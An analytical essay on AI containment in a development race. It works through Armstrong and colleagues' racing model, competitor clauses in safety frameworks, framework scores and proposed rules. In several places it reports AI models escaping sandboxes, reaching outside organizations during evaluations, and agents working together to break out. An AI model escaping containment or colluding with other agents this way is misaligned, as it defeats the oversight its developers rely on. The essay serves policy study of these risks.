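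With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, and so a 75% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to overtake, and it values a 5% chance of its own success no more than a 25% chance of the leader's. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.75.

This can happen even if neither team is reckless. If both start at total safety, the follower can win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8. The leader then makes a small cut to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and they continue until the leader reaches 0.25. If the follower agreed to stay behind and let the leader be completely safe, both teams' expected values would quadruple, from 0.25 to 1 for the leader and from 0.05 to 0.2 for the follower. But the follower could then get almost 0.8 by breaking the agreement.

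### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk for any number of teams, and for teams that know less about each other. They assume that capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is 1, giving up all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. If the maximum is 10, it helps only a tenth as much. With an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

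| What each team knows | Two teams, maximum 1 | Five teams, maximum 1 | Two teams, maximum 10 | Five teams, maximum 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% | 8% | 18% |

Risk falls sharply when precautions set a team back little compared with differences in capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and the maximum capability is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

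Armstrong and colleagues summarize their finding on information by saying that danger increases "the more teams know". Teams that know nothing about capability are the safest throughout the table. But when the maximum is 1, teams that know everyone's capability are slightly safer than teams that know only their own, and they acknowledge in the body of the paper that this can happen when enmity is below 1. Real laboratories are somewhere between those two conditions, because they can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones.

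### Changing the assumptions

In the racing model, safety always slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested to Armstrong that developers might need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. Containment can also save time by preventing stoppages. Suppose a container adds two weeks to a project and cuts the chance of an incident that stops all work for eight weeks from 40% to 10%. The team would lose an average of 2.8 weeks with the container and 3.2 weeks without it, so even a team that cared only about speed would use it. If the container instead cut the chance from 20% to 5%, it would delay the team by 0.8 weeks on average.

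This means that competition in the model can no longer push safety below the level at which precautions pay for themselves, and that level rises as incidents become more likely or more disruptive. The cheap checks that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked before July 2026 would probably have paid for themselves.

The model also has a single winner, whereas several laboratories sell AI today and the second-best one can still earn a lot. This has the same effect as lower enmity. With an enmity of 0.4 instead of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5. But the race starts again with every new generation of AI, and a laboratory that uses its lead for safety in one round has less of it for the next.

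The model's most misleading assumption for containment is that only the winner's safety matters. This is reasonable if the danger comes from the finished AI, but an AI can escape during a test in any laboratory, including one that is far behind. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI models reached real organizations during evaluations. The assumption therefore understates the danger from followers, who have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

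### Clauses about competitors

Some companies allow for competition in their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. If another developer releases an AI above either threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and then meet three conditions:

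1. The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
3. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The clause probably still stands. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with new laws, but it kept the older framework in use and called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the older framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI still used the Critical threshold to classify the Astra model in *Path to Astra* in September, and it doesn't seem to have published the new version yet.

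*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar provisions in other companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind added one when it revised its framework. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created most of the risk.

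Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. OpenAI's third condition limits this effect, because two companies that both followed it could not undercut each other. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

These clauses make more sense for misuse than for containment. If a rival already sells an AI that helps people make a weapon, a second company's refusal to help may prevent little harm, because customers can go to the rival. With escapes, each company's risk adds to the total. If a careless laboratory has a 5% yearly chance of a serious escape, a careful one has a 1% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 6%. If the careful laboratory relaxes to its rival's level, the chance rises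 to almost 10%. A company that honestly applied OpenAI's first condition could therefore hardly ever use a competitor as a reason to weaken its containment.

### How precisely companies define containment

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They use "containment" to mean information security that prevents people from stealing a model and prevents the model from copying itself out. The 2017 guidelines use the term more broadly, to include protecting tests and logs.

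Amazon scored 74% on its containment measures, Microsoft 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each. Meta scored 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored zero. Amazon did well because it filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. Such measures help protect a model from theft, but they wouldn't stop an agent under test from reaching someone else's website.

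The frameworks of the two leading laboratories were less specific about the levels where containment would be most expensive. OpenAI described its security measures in detail for models of High capability but not for Critical ones. Anthropic did so for its second safety level, but for the third it mostly described the results it wanted. The companies may not have wanted to commit themselves to heavy measures while their rivals were free to avoid them. Another possible reason is that nobody yet knew which measures would work.

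Under OpenAI's framework, a missing specification isn't a loophole, because the company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model. That is stricter than a vague promise of strong security. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI one of their four highest scores for its commitment to halt, but the score was only 50%. Most of the other companies had no clear, binding commitment to stop if their safeguards proved insufficient.

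Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, and they warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its promises. A company with less capable models can also promise strict measures more easily, since it may never have to use them. California can fine a large developer up to $1m each time it violates its own framework. This may encourage vague frameworks, because a company with a vague framework is harder to catch violating it. The maximum fine for one violation is also less than the $1.2m that a two-week stoppage cost the ten-person team in the earlier worked example.

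### Why two rivals accepted restrictions anyway

Despite these incentives, OpenAI resumed its most advanced training without live internet access in October 2026, and Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations the same month. Neither company had a guarantee that other competitors would follow.

Incidents are the best explanation, because they fit both the timing and the type of restriction. Models at both companies had reached systems they should not have, and both companies responded by limiting what models could reach. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for the tighter rules it announced in August. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An incident at one laboratory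 can also change another's estimate of the risk, and Anthropic searched its own records soon after OpenAI's disclosure.

Concern about reputation probably added to the pressure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked OpenAI's more cautious attitude in September to employee resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about agents that had worked together to break out of sandboxes. The warnings and the incidents came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Concern about reputation would explain why the companies announced their restrictions publicly, but a company that cared only about appearances could have chosen something easier than rebuilding its training environment.

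The evidence that regulators were a cause is weaker. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body that would test models across the industry. Neither required the companies to train offline, but the prospect of regulation may have encouraged them to act first in the hope of influencing the rules.

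OpenAI may have given up less by slowing down because it was short of computers. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and computers that aren't training a model can serve customers. No source says that this influenced the decision.

The two companies' public positions on safety were also converging. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that developers needed to "pace the frontier". Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. This promise differs from the behavior in the racing model, where rivals match each other's cuts to safety.

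None of this contradicts the 2017 prediction. The lasting restrictions are mostly medium containment. Stopping work was heavy containment, but OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. A laboratory can accept that for a week or two if its lead is longer than the pause. There is still no example of a leading developer working under heavy containment for long while its rivals did not.

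### Making containment cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues think developers have little control over how much speed a team gains by taking risks, because the technology largely determines it. They suggest directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Making containment less burdensome also reduces the advantage of taking risks.

If engineers halve the amount that each unit of safety takes off a team's score, the leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, can choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. If they halve the reduction again, it can choose total safety. The leader gives up the same amount of speed in all three cases. Fixing a conflict between a sandbox and a debugger can therefore improve safety in a race more than inventing a stronger barrier that slows work too much for any team to adopt.

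Shared tools such as AISI's sandboxes spread the cost of development over many teams and help followers, who have the least time to build their own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology because it can build trust and so reduce enmity. A laboratory can share the design of a container without revealing how capable its AI is, so it avoids the danger that such information creates in the model. But a flaw in a widely used tool exposes every laboratory that relies on it.

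Cheaper measures and shared tools don't require anyone to use containment. A team that considers even a light sandbox a nuisance can still go without one, and some protection will always take time, however cheap the tools become.

### Common rules

A rule that binds every team changes the race more directly. Suppose a regulator in the racing model sets a minimum safety level of 0.5. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader can now choose a level just under 0.7, instead of only 0.25, because the follower can't go below 0.5 to overtake it. The follower also benefits, since the value it puts on the leader's likely success rises from 0.05 to 0.14. Both teams therefore have a reason to support the rule, even though each would like to be the only one exempt from it.

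Siegler compares the summer of 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. They accept this because the rule applies to everyone. The cars also bunch up, so the leader stays in first place but loses most of its lead. The same could happen to laboratories that wait at an agreed limit while others catch up. If a lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, the safety level the leader can sustain drops from 0.75 to 0.25 once the race resumes. A temporary pause is therefore a poor substitute for a lasting minimum safety level.

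Existing and proposed rules require few specific containment measures. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a risk management framework that meets certain criteria. Judging by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, this includes assessing the risk of losing control of a model and protecting models with adequate cybersecurity, but the company seems to choose most of the measures itself. OpenAI's framework also mainly covers released models and applies to internal ones only in some cases, although developers need containment most before release.

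The White House plan has a similar weakness. A government that vets a model just before release can keep a dangerous product off the market, but by then the developer has already trained the model and run the most dangerous tests.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the Hugging Face incident and other cases show that the industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. It calls on governments to require developers, and the companies that run or use AI, to secure the systems they control. According to the ai-today.org summary, OpenAI later proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers having to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open where the threshold would be and how to pass the check. The proposal could eventually require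 medium containment in the form of monitoring, but it does not yet specify any.

A more concrete containment rule might require that tests of hacking ability block outgoing traffic by default, that someone verify this before each test, and that a run stop automatically if the model reaches the internet. An inspector can check all three far more easily than whether an AI has good intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of this, so the rule would add little to their costs and would mostly affect their competitors. That makes it easier to win the two companies' support, but it also gives smaller companies reason to be suspicious. eWeek notes that a 20% overhead raises the barrier to entry for new developers. In the racing model, having fewer teams usually reduces risk, though customers may face higher prices.

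Any minimum also needs inspection. In the example with a minimum of 0.5, a follower that secretly went slightly below it would win the race and raise its expected value from 0.14 to almost 0.5. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Inspectors like these could confirm that a container meets a common standard without telling rivals how capable the AI inside it is. But OpenAI chose to invite them, and a laboratory with something to hide could decline to.

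Getting every serious competitor to accept a rule is harder still. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expected OpenAI to find it difficult to get all the leading developers to agree on how to slow down. One competitor that refuses can undo most of the rule's benefit. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of a team that follows the rule and 0.3 ahead of one that doesn't. If the leader's safety is above 0.375, the second team will cut its precautions and overtake, so the leader can't stay ahead with the safety of 0.7 that the rule would otherwise have allowed.
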